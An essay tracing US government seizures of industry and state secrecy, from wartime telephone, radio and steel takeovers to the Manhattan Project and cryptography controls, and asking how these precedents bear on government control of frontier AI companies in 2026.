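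Within a year the Post Office had barred more than 400 issues of American periodicals. It barred an issue of one magazine for suggesting that the war be paid for with taxes instead of loans. Officials also seized a pamphlet that criticised censorship. Burleson withdrew the cheap postal rate of the *Milwaukee Leader*, a socialist daily. According to Glende's *Victor Berger's Dangerous Ideas*, he did so without any court review, and the change multiplied the paper's mailing costs by seven and cut its circulation by more than a third. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1921. The dissenting justices warned that it gave the postmaster general potentially despotic power, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Milwaukee Social Democratic Publishing Co. v. Burleson*.

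Once Burleson had the wires, he controlled both the delivery of newspapers and the fastest way for news to reach them. In the wartime pamphlet *Muzzling the Press*, Barry warned that officials could now censor a story without banning it, by saying that government business needed the wires and holding the story back until it was no longer news. This was a prediction, but Barry also described punishments that had already happened. After newspapers printed details of a Senate report on aircraft production, officials stopped the *Christian Science Monitor* from circulating for three days. The *New York Times* had printed the report in full, so Senator Henry Cabot Lodge was exaggerating when he complained that America's enemies and allies knew what it contained and only Americans did not.

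The companies got their wires back less than nine months after the armistice. Mail censorship lasted much longer. Wilson announced in November 1918 that it would stop, but Burleson ignored him and kept denying the reduced postal rate to publications he disliked until he left office in March 1921. The Marxists Internet Archive's *Letter to President Woodrow Wilson* (1920) shows that Burleson was still asking Wilson for guidance on the subject in September 1920.

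The same official held both powers during the same war, so neither explains the difference. Higher telephone charges affected millions of people, who could see the amount on their bills, and AT&T and the state regulators had influence in Congress. Censorship fell mostly on small radical papers with few powerful allies, and their publishers often could not find out which rule they had broken. Secrecy probably wasn't the only reason censorship lasted, because many respectable Americans approved of silencing radicals. In 1917 the *New York Times* had praised the government for making "a good beginning".

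### The Navy and the founding of RCA

Radio was the most military of the industries seized in the First World War. Wilson took control of it on 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the war. The Navy absorbed more than 50 commercial stations, closed the rest, and made amateurs take down their aerials and seal their equipment. Competing patents had blocked progress on vacuum tubes, so the government protected manufacturers from infringement suits. The Navy also bought patents and stations from private companies.

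Ten days after the armistice, the Navy's supporters in Congress introduced a bill to make its control permanent. Janson and Yoo report that the Navy had alienated the large companies and the amateurs, and that its purchases had angered the committee. The bill failed, as did another attempt in 1919.

Congress ended military control of radio, but the Navy decided who would own the industry. It refused to let radio return to its previous owners because it believed that British interests controlled the American Marconi Company. The Navy asked Owen Young, General Electric's chief lawyer, to form an American replacement, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). American Marconi transferred all its assets to RCA in exchange for shares. RCA's charter allowed only US citizens to be officers or directors and limited foreigners to a fifth of the stock. RCA, General Electric and AT&T then agreed to share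 their patents, which created a monopoly with the government's approval.

### The seizures of the Second World War

President Roosevelt used takeovers mainly to keep production going during labour disputes. He began in June 1941, before the US entered the war, with a North American Aviation aircraft factory. In May 1943 he took over about 3,300 coal mines. Congress put such seizures on a firmer legal footing that June, when it passed the War Labor Disputes Act over his veto. He took the railways in December 1943 and gave them back after 19 days. In the last three months of the war, the government seized about one plant a week.

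The department store chain Montgomery Ward was a doubtful example of war production, but the government seized parts of it twice in 1944. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, had refused to follow the War Labor Board's orders to honour union contracts. In April Roosevelt told the Commerce Department to seize the company's main Chicago site, and soldiers forcibly removed Avery from his office. The government soon gave the site back, but Avery remained defiant, and in December Roosevelt sent the Army to take over facilities in several states. The company lost in the appeals court. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Truman had returned the stores, and the justices dismissed it without deciding whether the seizure was lawful.

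Some short takeovers did lasting good. In August 1944 white transit workers in Philadelphia went on strike to stop their employer from training black drivers. The Army ran the system for two weeks, the training resumed, and the company returned to private control with a desegregated workforce.

The government kept enemy-owned companies much longer. It took control of 17 American subsidiaries of foreign firms, mostly German and Japanese, worth about $195 million in total. Hanna calculates that it held them for a median of seven years. It did not sell the chemical company General Aniline & Film until 1965, two decades after the war. The foreign owners had no votes and little public sympathy, so politicians were under less pressure to give up the companies.

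Seizures continued after the Second World War. Truman took control of hundreds of railways in 1946 and did so again in 1948 and 1950. The 1950 takeover lasted until 1952.

### Truman loses the steel mills

In the spring of 1952, during the Korean War, the United Steelworkers were preparing to strike. A federal wage board had proposed a settlement that the union accepted, but the steel companies refused to pay higher wages unless they could also raise prices. On 8 April Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to take over most of the country's steel mills.

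Truman could instead have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which allowed a president to send strikers back to work for 80 days. According to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Congress had passed the act over his veto, and many people considered it hostile to labour.

The companies sued immediately. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a government lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, told the trial judge that courts had no power over a president's actions in an emergency. The judge rejected this and ruled for the companies. An appeals court let the government keep the mills while the case continued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three.

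The most influential opinion came from Justice Robert Jackson. As Roosevelt's attorney general he had defended the seizure of North American Aviation in 1941, so he knew the case for emergency power from the inside. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, began by observing that such powers have practical advantages as well as grave dangers. He then divided presidential actions into three categories:

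1. **Congress has authorised the action.** The president has all the powers of the office plus any that Congress can delegate, and a court will seldom intervene. Wilson's seizure of the telephones belongs here.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the president and Congress may share authority. The result is likely to depend on the circumstances.
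3. **Congress has expressly or implicitly opposed the action.** The president can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to the office and that Congress cannot override. This is the weakest position.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had set out other ways to deal with such disputes, and Truman had not followed them. Only two of the six justices in the majority, Hugo Black and William Douglas, held that a president always needs permission from Congress to seize private property. The other four left open the possibility that a more serious emergency could justify a seizure without that permission.

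Truman obeyed the ruling and returned the mills. About 600,000 workers then went on strike for seven weeks, and he considered a second seizure under a different law. The settlement gave the workers roughly what the wage board had proposed and the companies a large price increase.

A president who seized an AI company today might fall into Jackson's second or third category, depending on whether a court treated the lapse of the Defense Production Act's requisition power as silence from Congress or as a refusal. If Congress authorised the seizure, as it authorised takeovers in 1918, the case would move into the first category, and the owners could probably hope for little more than compensation.

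### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

Unlike the companies seized in wartime, those that the government took over in the financial crisis needed its money. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion to keep it from collapsing. In return the government received a 77.9% stake, which it placed in a trust. Politicians did not control the shares directly, because three trustees from the private financial sector had full power to vote them. The Treasury sold the last of its AIG shares in December 2012.

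The government was more assertive with General Motors. After an initial rescue of $13.4 billion, the Obama administration made further help conditional on the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, leaving. GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009, and the Treasury provided another $30.1 billion. The court process moved GM's useful assets into a new company, in which the US government held 60.8% of the shares. The Treasury cut this stake to about a third by selling shares to investors in 2010, and sold the rest by the end of 2013. Hanna puts the overall loss on the car industry rescue at $10 billion to $11 billion.

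The public could follow most of this, though the size of a stake did not always show how officials used it. The government also owned 73.8% of GMAC, GM's former lending business, and could appoint six of its eleven directors. A congressional oversight panel strongly criticised how the Treasury managed that investment, and Hanna cites a legal scholar who concluded that the true extent of government control was unknown.

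### Why most of these takeovers ended

The owners usually kept a legal claim to their property. Railway and telephone shareholders kept their shares, so the government could hand back control without finding a buyer. Owners were also organised enough to lobby and had the money to sue, but this was less of a safeguard when they profited from government control, as the railways did.

Congress often wrote an end date into the law, and it was clear when a war had ended. Legislators could also see what a takeover cost. The railway deficit and the telephone charges gave opponents figures to use in hearings, and the Navy's purchases of radio companies helped defeat its plan for permanent control.

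Courts heard many of the disputes, but judges ended the takeover in only one of the seven cases, steel. They upheld Burleson's control of the wires and sided with the government over Montgomery Ward. In those cases, they mainly made officials defend their actions in public. Congress and the voters did more than the courts to end the takeovers.

### Permanent takeovers are becoming more common

Some emergency measures became permanent. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress replaced private airport security firms with a federal agency, which recruited about 60,000 people in its first year and still screens passengers. Amtrak, the public passenger railway, started in 1971 after a large private railway company collapsed, and most observers expected it to close soon. In September 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it still controlled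 them when Hanna wrote his history more than a decade later.

The pattern is changing outside the United States too. Mulder describes the present surge of nationalisations as the fourth in a century, after those of the 1930s, the late 1940s and the 1970s. Governments reversed most of their takeovers from the 2008 crisis. Mulder finds that more of those since the late 2010s have been permanent, but he gives no count. Britain has nationalised railways and steelmaking since 2020. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has seized assets worth more than $48 billion, including ports and factories.

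Mulder attributes the surge to geopolitical conflict, unstable commodity markets and demand for the minerals used in renewable energy. Inflation also lowers the real cost of compensating owners, and one successful takeover encourages others. Investors can usually discourage nationalisation by moving their money abroad. Governments are nationalising even though capital moves easily, which suggests to him that they have unusually strong reasons.

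AI partly fits his account, because many governments now want control of anything they consider vital to competition with other states. It is otherwise a poor match, because most of his examples are mines, utilities and factories, which stay in place after a takeover, while an AI company also depends on a few thousand specialists who could resign.

### How far the comparison applies to frontier AI

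Americans could judge how McAdoo ran the railroads and Burleson the telephones because they rode the trains and paid the telephone bills. If a classified AI programme produced a weak or dangerous model, only its staff and a few officials might know. Burleson's censorship of the mail may be a better guide to such a programme than his year in charge of the telephones, because the censorship rules were unexplained and the victims were scattered.

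Judges and legislators also understood what a steel mill produced and could weigh Truman's claim that a strike would endanger the troops. If a president seized an AI company because of what an unreleased model could do, a court might have to rely on the government's own description of the danger.

The most important difference is that officials would have more to lose by giving up control of AI. Keeping the telephone network after 1919 would not have helped Burleson resist Congress, and Truman could not use steel mills to defy the Supreme Court. A government that controlled far better AI than anyone else would have a military reason to keep it, and the people in charge could also use it to make themselves harder to remove. The nearest precedent for the military motive is radio, where the Navy would not let the largest company return to its old owners.

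The government could also give up less control by returning an AI company than by returning a railway, because officials could hand back the shares, offices and data centres while keeping a copy of the model weights. The emergency might have no clear end, since there would be no armistice and a rival could always be about to catch up.

Some of the old safeguards would still work. AI companies have wealthy shareholders and good lawyers, and Anthropic has already taken the Pentagon to court. They have millions of customers, who would notice at once if a government takeover made their services worse or more expensive. Customer pressure would be strongest if officials seized a whole company. If they took only its unreleased models and left the public products alone, most customers would have no reason to complain.

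## Does secrecy outlast the emergency? The atomic bomb programmes

The atomic bomb project is a better test than Burleson's telephones of what happens to a secret programme after an emergency ends, because outsiders could see almost nothing of it. The Army handed the project to a civilian agency less than 17 months after the bombing of Hiroshima. By then Congress had written much of the secrecy into law, and officials went on to use that secrecy to hide mistakes and abuses as well as bomb designs.

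### Keeping half a million workers in the dark

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944. Turnover was so high that it made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes these figures from a once-secret personnel report and estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the country spent on the war.

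The Army could not hide factories of that size, so it hid their purpose. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, describes how the Army compartmentalised the work by organising employees into small teams and forbidding them to discuss or inspect each other's work. Managers split up factory blueprints so that no one person could learn much from them, and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. In June 1943 the laboratories in Chicago and Los Alamos signed an agreement naming the scientists who could exchange information. Even these scientists could not discuss weapons, production reactors or schedules through the ordinary channels.

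Many scientists thought these rules slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because it stopped people realising that they could produce enough uranium-235. Nobody can test his figure, and he disliked the Army's whole approach, but milder critics also worried that the laboratories were exchanging too little information. Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after a month and compared the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back".

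The Manhattan Project's secrecy rules apparently kept out German and Japanese spies, but not Soviet ones. Investigators found about 100 instances of espionage and broke up Soviet operations in Berkeley and Chicago, but they learned of the most useful leaks, at Los Alamos, only after the war. One of the spies there was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team. Compartmentalisation could do little to stop him because he needed secret information for his job.

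### How Congress paid for the bomb

At first the War Department paid for the project from general funds that Congress had voted for Army engineering and for "expediting production". By 1944 the project needed more money, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, went to the leaders of Congress with George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. According to *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010), they told three members of the House and four senators, out of 531 members of Congress.

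The House leaders approved the plan without reservation. They agreed to let the Army conceal its requests inside larger ones, and to tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those requests. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson, puts the sum hidden under "expediting production" in 1944 at $800 million. Edmondson searched the floor debate records and found no questions about it. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, caught one of the congressmen who knew talking to a journalist. Rayburn told the journalist that a good American would not write about it, and the story never appeared.

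A few outsiders in Congress became suspicious. Senator Harry Truman's committee, which looked for waste in war production, decided to visit the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to dissuade. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes a meeting in February 1945 at which Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Patterson, who was the official asking the congressmen for the money, had told them at the meeting that he didn't know the nature of the project himself.

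Pry calls it a myth that Congress played no part in the Manhattan Project, and he is right that the project's funding depended on a few congressional leaders who knew what it was for. But these leaders provided very little oversight, and their main task was to stop their colleagues from asking questions. They could have refused the money, but a leader opposing the bomb would have had to do so without telling other members why.

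### Truman's briefing

Truman became vice president in January 1945 but learned almost nothing about the bomb until Roosevelt died on 12 April. Stimson mentioned it shortly after Truman became president, but did not press for a proper meeting until 24 April. In *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), Stimson explained that he had held back because of the pressure on the new president.

Truman and Stimson met the next day with General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Groves brought a 23-page report on the science, the factories, the plan for using the bomb and the state of foreign research, according to documents collected in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. The meeting lasted 45 minutes at most. Stimson had brought a shorter memo warning that the United States could not keep its monopoly indefinitely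 and that the weapon might destroy modern civilisation.

Truman may never have fully understood the plan. On 25 July he wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, not women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one", but the target was the city of Hiroshima. Most scholars doubt that Truman was that mistaken, but Wellerstein thinks he believed what he wrote. Wellerstein also finds it unclear whether Truman realised that the Army would drop two bombs in quick succession. If Wellerstein is right, the one elected official with authority over the bomb understood less about its use than the generals who worked for him.

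### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Some of the project's scientists tried to influence the decision. On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, finished a secret report on the bomb's political consequences. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because other countries already knew the basic physics, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make it much harder to persuade the world to accept international controls. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations.

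The Franck Report also questioned whether the American public, if it knew what the bomb could do, would support being the first country to use it on civilians. Army censors completely inked out one sentence of the report. They also changed "million" to "thousand" where it had described the bomb as a million times more destructive than a rocket.

Franck took the report to Washington, and four leading physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, considered the idea of a demonstration. They replied within days that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. So only people already in the project considered the proposal.

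Szilard then wrote directly to the president. *Szilard Petition* (Szilard, 1945) opens with a warning that discoveries unknown to the American people might soon affect the nation's welfare. About 70 scientists signed it in Chicago, and 67 signed a version circulated at Oak Ridge, the uranium works in Tennessee. According to the Nuclear Museum, neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the Army bombed Hiroshima.

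Truman might well have ignored the petition. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper report on the project's files, found that a few objections did reach him, including one from Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, who wanted to warn Japan first. But Szilard's colleagues had nobody else to appeal to, because sending the petition to a senator or a newspaper would have been a crime. An officer could therefore silence all of them by delaying it.

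### What peace changed

Truman announced the bomb on 6 August 1945. Six days later the government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. *The Bomb Goes Public*, a chapter of an official history, says that officials meant it to satisfy public curiosity without revealing secrets. Americans were astonished to learn that the project was comparable in size to their car industry. Pry notes that the report also helped Soviet scientists separate isotopes, one of the hardest steps in making a bomb.

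The War Department wanted Congress to pass a law quickly. *The May-Johnson Bill*, from the same history, describes how Groves and Bush defended the sweeping powers the bill gave a new atomic commission. Many scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed the bill, partly because it allowed military officers to serve on the commission and partly because it set harsh penalties for security violations. This time they could speak to legislators and reporters. The bill stalled, and Congress took up one from Senator Brien McMahon instead.

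McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It put five civilians in charge of a new Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the laboratories and factories from the Army on 1 January 1947. The state kept its monopoly. The commission owned all the material that could fuel a bomb, and private companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954.

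The contractors' record partly supports Aschenbrenner's expectation that companies would return to civilian work. The chemical company DuPont, which had built and run the plutonium works at Hanford, left in 1946 as it had always intended. But the programme became permanent. General Electric replaced DuPont, and Hanford went on making plutonium until 1987.

The Act also created a new kind of secret called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power, except for anything the commission judged safe to publish. Unlike ordinary classified information, which an official has to mark as secret, restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. If a physicist with no government connection works out a bomb design at home, the design is secret. A similar law for AI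 could cover a company's own research even if the government had no contract with the company and had not taken it over.

### A watchdog that did not know the number of bombs

Congress gave itself a stronger position than it had held during the war. The Act set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee could also write legislation, an unusual power for a joint committee.

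The members were reluctant to use their right to know. In January 1949 McMahon, who had just become chairman, admitted to a business audience that he did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. In the speech, *Address by Senator Brien McMahon before the Economic Club of Detroit* (McMahon, 1949), he complained that Congress had bought a defence package "sight unseen". Legislators were debating a 65,000-ton aircraft carrier and a larger air force, and they could not sensibly decide on either, or on the taxes to pay for them, without knowing whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

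McMahon's committee could have asked for the number of bombs, but he thought that would solve only part of the problem. Only one of Michigan's two senators sat on the committee. If he alone knew the number, the other would have to vote on his colleague's word, and voters could not judge either of them. McMahon distinguished the number of bombs from their design, which he thought every patriot would want to keep secret. The government had published how many heavy bombers it was building, but not how to build them.

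He also gave two arguments against publishing the figure, and said he had not made up his mind. He argued that an enemy could prepare more easily for a known threat, and that a small number might encourage an attack. Declassified records later showed that the United States had about 50 bombs in 1948. That supports the argument for secrecy, since the arsenal was weaker than many people imagined. But secrecy also meant that Congress was planning the country's defence around a weapon it knew very little about.

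The joint committee became one of the most powerful in Congress. It did much of its work in private and strongly supported both nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics complained that it promoted the industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

### The hydrogen bomb debate

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than many American officials had expected. The US government then had to decide whether to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. Bush and James Conant, another leader of wartime research, had warned Stimson about hydrogen weapons in September 1944, but the public had heard very little about them.

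The commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October and unanimously opposed a crash programme. Most warned that the weapon might become an instrument of genocide. The commissioners opposed the programme by three to two. The military chiefs wanted it, and McMahon privately urged Truman to go ahead, nine months after asking how the public could judge what it was not allowed to know.

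Americans learned about the debate by accident. On 1 November, while arguing on television for tighter secrecy, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, a member of the joint committee, revealed that scientists were working on a bomb far more powerful than the one dropped on Japan. Newspapers reported the disclosure but had few facts. Truman approved the programme on 31 January 1950 after a meeting of about seven minutes. Soon afterwards the commission had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe.

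The government's process for deciding on the hydrogen bomb was better than its process in 1945, because Truman heard from several bodies that disagreed, and some advised him against developing it. The public did not benefit, because it could not read the advisers' report until 1974. Voters might have made the same choice as Truman, especially with a Soviet bomb in the news, but they had no chance to hear the opposing case from the people who understood it best.

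### How long other secrets lasted

Governments kept some nuclear secrets for decades, including many that would have been no use to anyone building a bomb.

| What officials hid | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections into 18 American hospital patients | 1945–1947 | In outline in the 1970s; the identities of some patients in 1993 |
| A deliberate release of radioactive iodine at Hanford | December 1949 | 1986 |
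| The explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym, in the Soviet Union | September 1957 | Abroad in 1976; the Soviet government admitted it in 1989 |
| The full report on a reactor fire at Windscale, in England | October 1957 | 1988 |

President Clinton set up an official inquiry into radiation experiments in January 1994, after a newspaper in Albuquerque traced some of the people whom doctors had injected with plutonium. The inquiry reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses that were unlikely to harm anyone, and researchers had published many of them openly. But the doctors who gave the plutonium injections apparently did not tell most of the patients what they were receiving. The doctors wanted to learn how the body gets rid of plutonium so that they could protect the bomb project's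 workers.

In a 1947 memo, a commission official ordered staff to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Wartime security could explain why doctors kept quiet in 1945, but it cannot explain this order. The inquiry concluded that officials had hidden such information to avoid embarrassment and legal claims. Current classification rules forbid secrecy for these reasons.

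The legal category of restricted data faced its hardest court test in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, used public sources and interviews to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works, and wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine. The government argued that the article contained restricted data even if Morland had never seen a secret document, and in March a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing it. In September another newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

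The law survived because no higher court ruled on whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret. According to Statecraft, the government also still kept about a third of the wartime project's official history classified in 2024.

### Secrecy without a legislature or a free press

The Soviet bomb programme faced no elected legislature or independent newspapers. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, who had led the secret police, in charge of a special committee to build the bomb. The programme used prisoners to construct closed towns that did not appear on maps. Wellerstein cites an estimate of about 600,000 workers, close to the American total, though he suspects that fewer of the Soviet workers could leave if they disliked the conditions.

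Beria compartmentalised his programme at least as strictly as Groves did. The scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, saw reports from the spies in America, but most of his colleagues did not know where his good ideas came from. After Stalin's death in 1953, Beria's rivals arrested him and accused him of approving a hydrogen bomb test without telling the rest of the leadership. They had reasons to discredit him, but the charge was believable because he controlled both the weapons and the secret police.

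The accident near Kyshtym happened after his death, on 29 September 1957. The cooling system of a radioactive waste tank failed at the Mayak plutonium works, and the tank exploded. A local newspaper described the strange colours in the sky as northern lights. Over the next two years the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of contaminated villages, often without telling them why. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the accident in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had received reports of an accident years earlier, but released them only in 1977, when campaigners requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

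The Windscale reactor caught fire eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, in a country with a parliament and a free press. The British government could not hide the fire because it had to stop farmers from selling milk across about 500 square kilometres. It published a short account within weeks, but the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full report because he feared it would discourage the United States from sharing nuclear technology.

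A free press did not guarantee early disclosure. In 1949 Hanford's managers deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plutonium production, and Americans did not find out for 36 years. Soviet citizens waited nearly 32 years for their government to admit the Kyshtym accident. Kyshtym was a far larger disaster, though, and the Soviet government moved 10,000 people from their homes. An American government would have struggled to do that without explaining it to a newspaper or a member of Congress.

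In all three countries, officials could hide a danger people could not see or feel. Independent institutions made the biggest difference when the harm was too obvious to hide, and after a secret got out. American scientists defeated the May-Johnson bill within months of the end of the war. The families of some plutonium patients received compensation in the 1990s, after reporters and a public inquiry established what happened.

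### Cryptography escaped government control

The US government also tried to keep control of cryptography and largely failed. Until the 1970s, the government was almost the only American user of strong encryption. Then companies began to need encryption for computer networks, and publicly funded academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA feared losing its ability to read foreign messages.

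According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), the agency asked the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research, without success. It also warned a professional society that a conference on the subject would break arms export rules. Newspapers reported this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency tried talking to universities instead, and for a while this worked. Researchers accepted that some security review was legitimate, and both sides agreed on its limits.

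That agreement broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on encryption. The government treated strong encryption as a munition and refused to let companies sell it abroad, except for some products that kept a spare key for the authorities. Foreign competitors faced no such limits, so American firms lost sales. In 1996 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Courts began to treat the export rules as a possible violation of free speech, and the government dropped most of them within a few years.

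Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the people the NSA worried about most could still get it. The controls also made everyone less safe, because engineers built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into common standards, where attackers could exploit it long after the rules ended. Researchers found a related weakness in emergency-service radios as late as 2023.

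The government controlled nuclear weapons more successfully than cryptography because a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and need huge factories to process, whereas anyone can copy an encryption method. Frontier AI resembles both, because training a model requires large data centres that officials can find and inspect, but a thief can copy the finished weights. Cryptography also had commercial users who wanted the secrecy to end and had money and lawyers, while for years the government was the only customer for atomic bombs. AI companies resemble the firms that fought the export rules on cryptography, at least for the models they sell.

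### How far to trust the comparison

The Manhattan Project is famous partly because it was so unusual. An exploratory attempt to forecast whether the US government will control the first AGI began with a list of important technologies from 1880 to 2023 that seemed similar to AGI in some way. It defined control as making at least half of the main decisions about development and deployment at the time of the invention. With shared control counted as a fraction, the government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 cases, or 28%.

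Governments controlled 35% of the technologies invented during the world wars and the Cold War, compared with 19% in other periods. The share was 38% among the most expensive projects, which frontier AI resembles, but there were only eight of these, so reclassifying one would change the result to 25% or 50%. The list also omits some obvious candidates, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Even so, private or academic developers seem to have controlled most important inventions, including those made in wartime. The Manhattan Project is therefore weak evidence that the government will take over AI, but it is still good evidence of what can happen to oversight if it does. The forecast recorded only who controlled each technology when it first worked, so it doesn't measure how long governments kept control.

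Vermeer instead chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI like one of them, and because the four differ from each other. This sample can show how different controls work, but not how often they succeed. He thinks the nuclear model might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI became cheap, he would consider genetic engineering as a model, since scientists in that field agreed in the 1970s to pause some experiments until they had written safety rules. He advises caution about copying the controls on encryption.

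Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, starts from the nuclear comparison because it had become the dominant one in American policy. In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons concentrates on who gives the orders, how safety works, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project, three aspects she thought other critics had neglected. She cites two experts who point out that nuclear history has no equivalent of publicly releasing a powerful model that anyone can then use and improve. Unlike a nuclear launch, which kills directly, a released model causes harm later, when people misuse it.

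Gibbons finds the comparison more useful as a warning about giving one person too much power. The chief executives of AI companies can decide by themselves to release models that might eventually harm millions of people, much as the president alone can order a nuclear launch. The president's authority grew out of an attempt to restrain use of the bomb. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to use it on Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948 a national security policy confirmed that the decision belonged to the president. The president still has this authority, although members of Congress have proposed laws to stop a president from launching first without wider agreement, and polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with the arrangement.

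## Can secrecy and control arrive without ownership? US policy on frontier AI in 2026

By early December 2026 the US government had not taken over any frontier AI company, and there was no public report that it held shares in one. But it had made Anthropic switch off its two newest models worldwide, persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch to about 20 customers, and written rules, which it would not publish, for reviewing future models. Officials did all this in about two months, without a new law.

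### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Much of it concerns the defence of government computer networks, but its third section directs agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of new AI models. The director of the NSA sets the threshold that a model must pass to become a "covered frontier model", after consulting White House advisers and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may have to ask whether its own model is covered.

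The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, which are organisations that get early access partly to protect critical infrastructure such as utilities and banks.

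Under the order, officials get a model 30 days before the company's partners do, and the public gets it last. Press reports often say instead that the 30 days come before public release. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have a model before the public does. A company could give a model to officials on 1 March and to its partners on 31 March, and the public might still be waiting in June.

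The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer restricts officials less than it seems to, because it covers only that section and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt forced into the voluntary scheme would need some other legal ground to sue.

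The White House denied in a post that it conducted oversight of AI models, saying such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Daily, Halse and colleagues, who are lawyers, quote the post in their summary of the order for clients. An earlier version of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, and lobbying reduced this to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, and that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

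Three days after the order, Trump issued a national security memo on the use of AI. Chatham House reports that the memo instructed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. In the Heron example, such a limit allowed the company to refuse to help hack an opposition politician's aides. The memo therefore weakens one of the main checks that private supply is supposed to provide.

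### Anthropic switches off its newest models

The order provided for early access, one of the milder forms of state control, but ten days later the government used a much stronger one.

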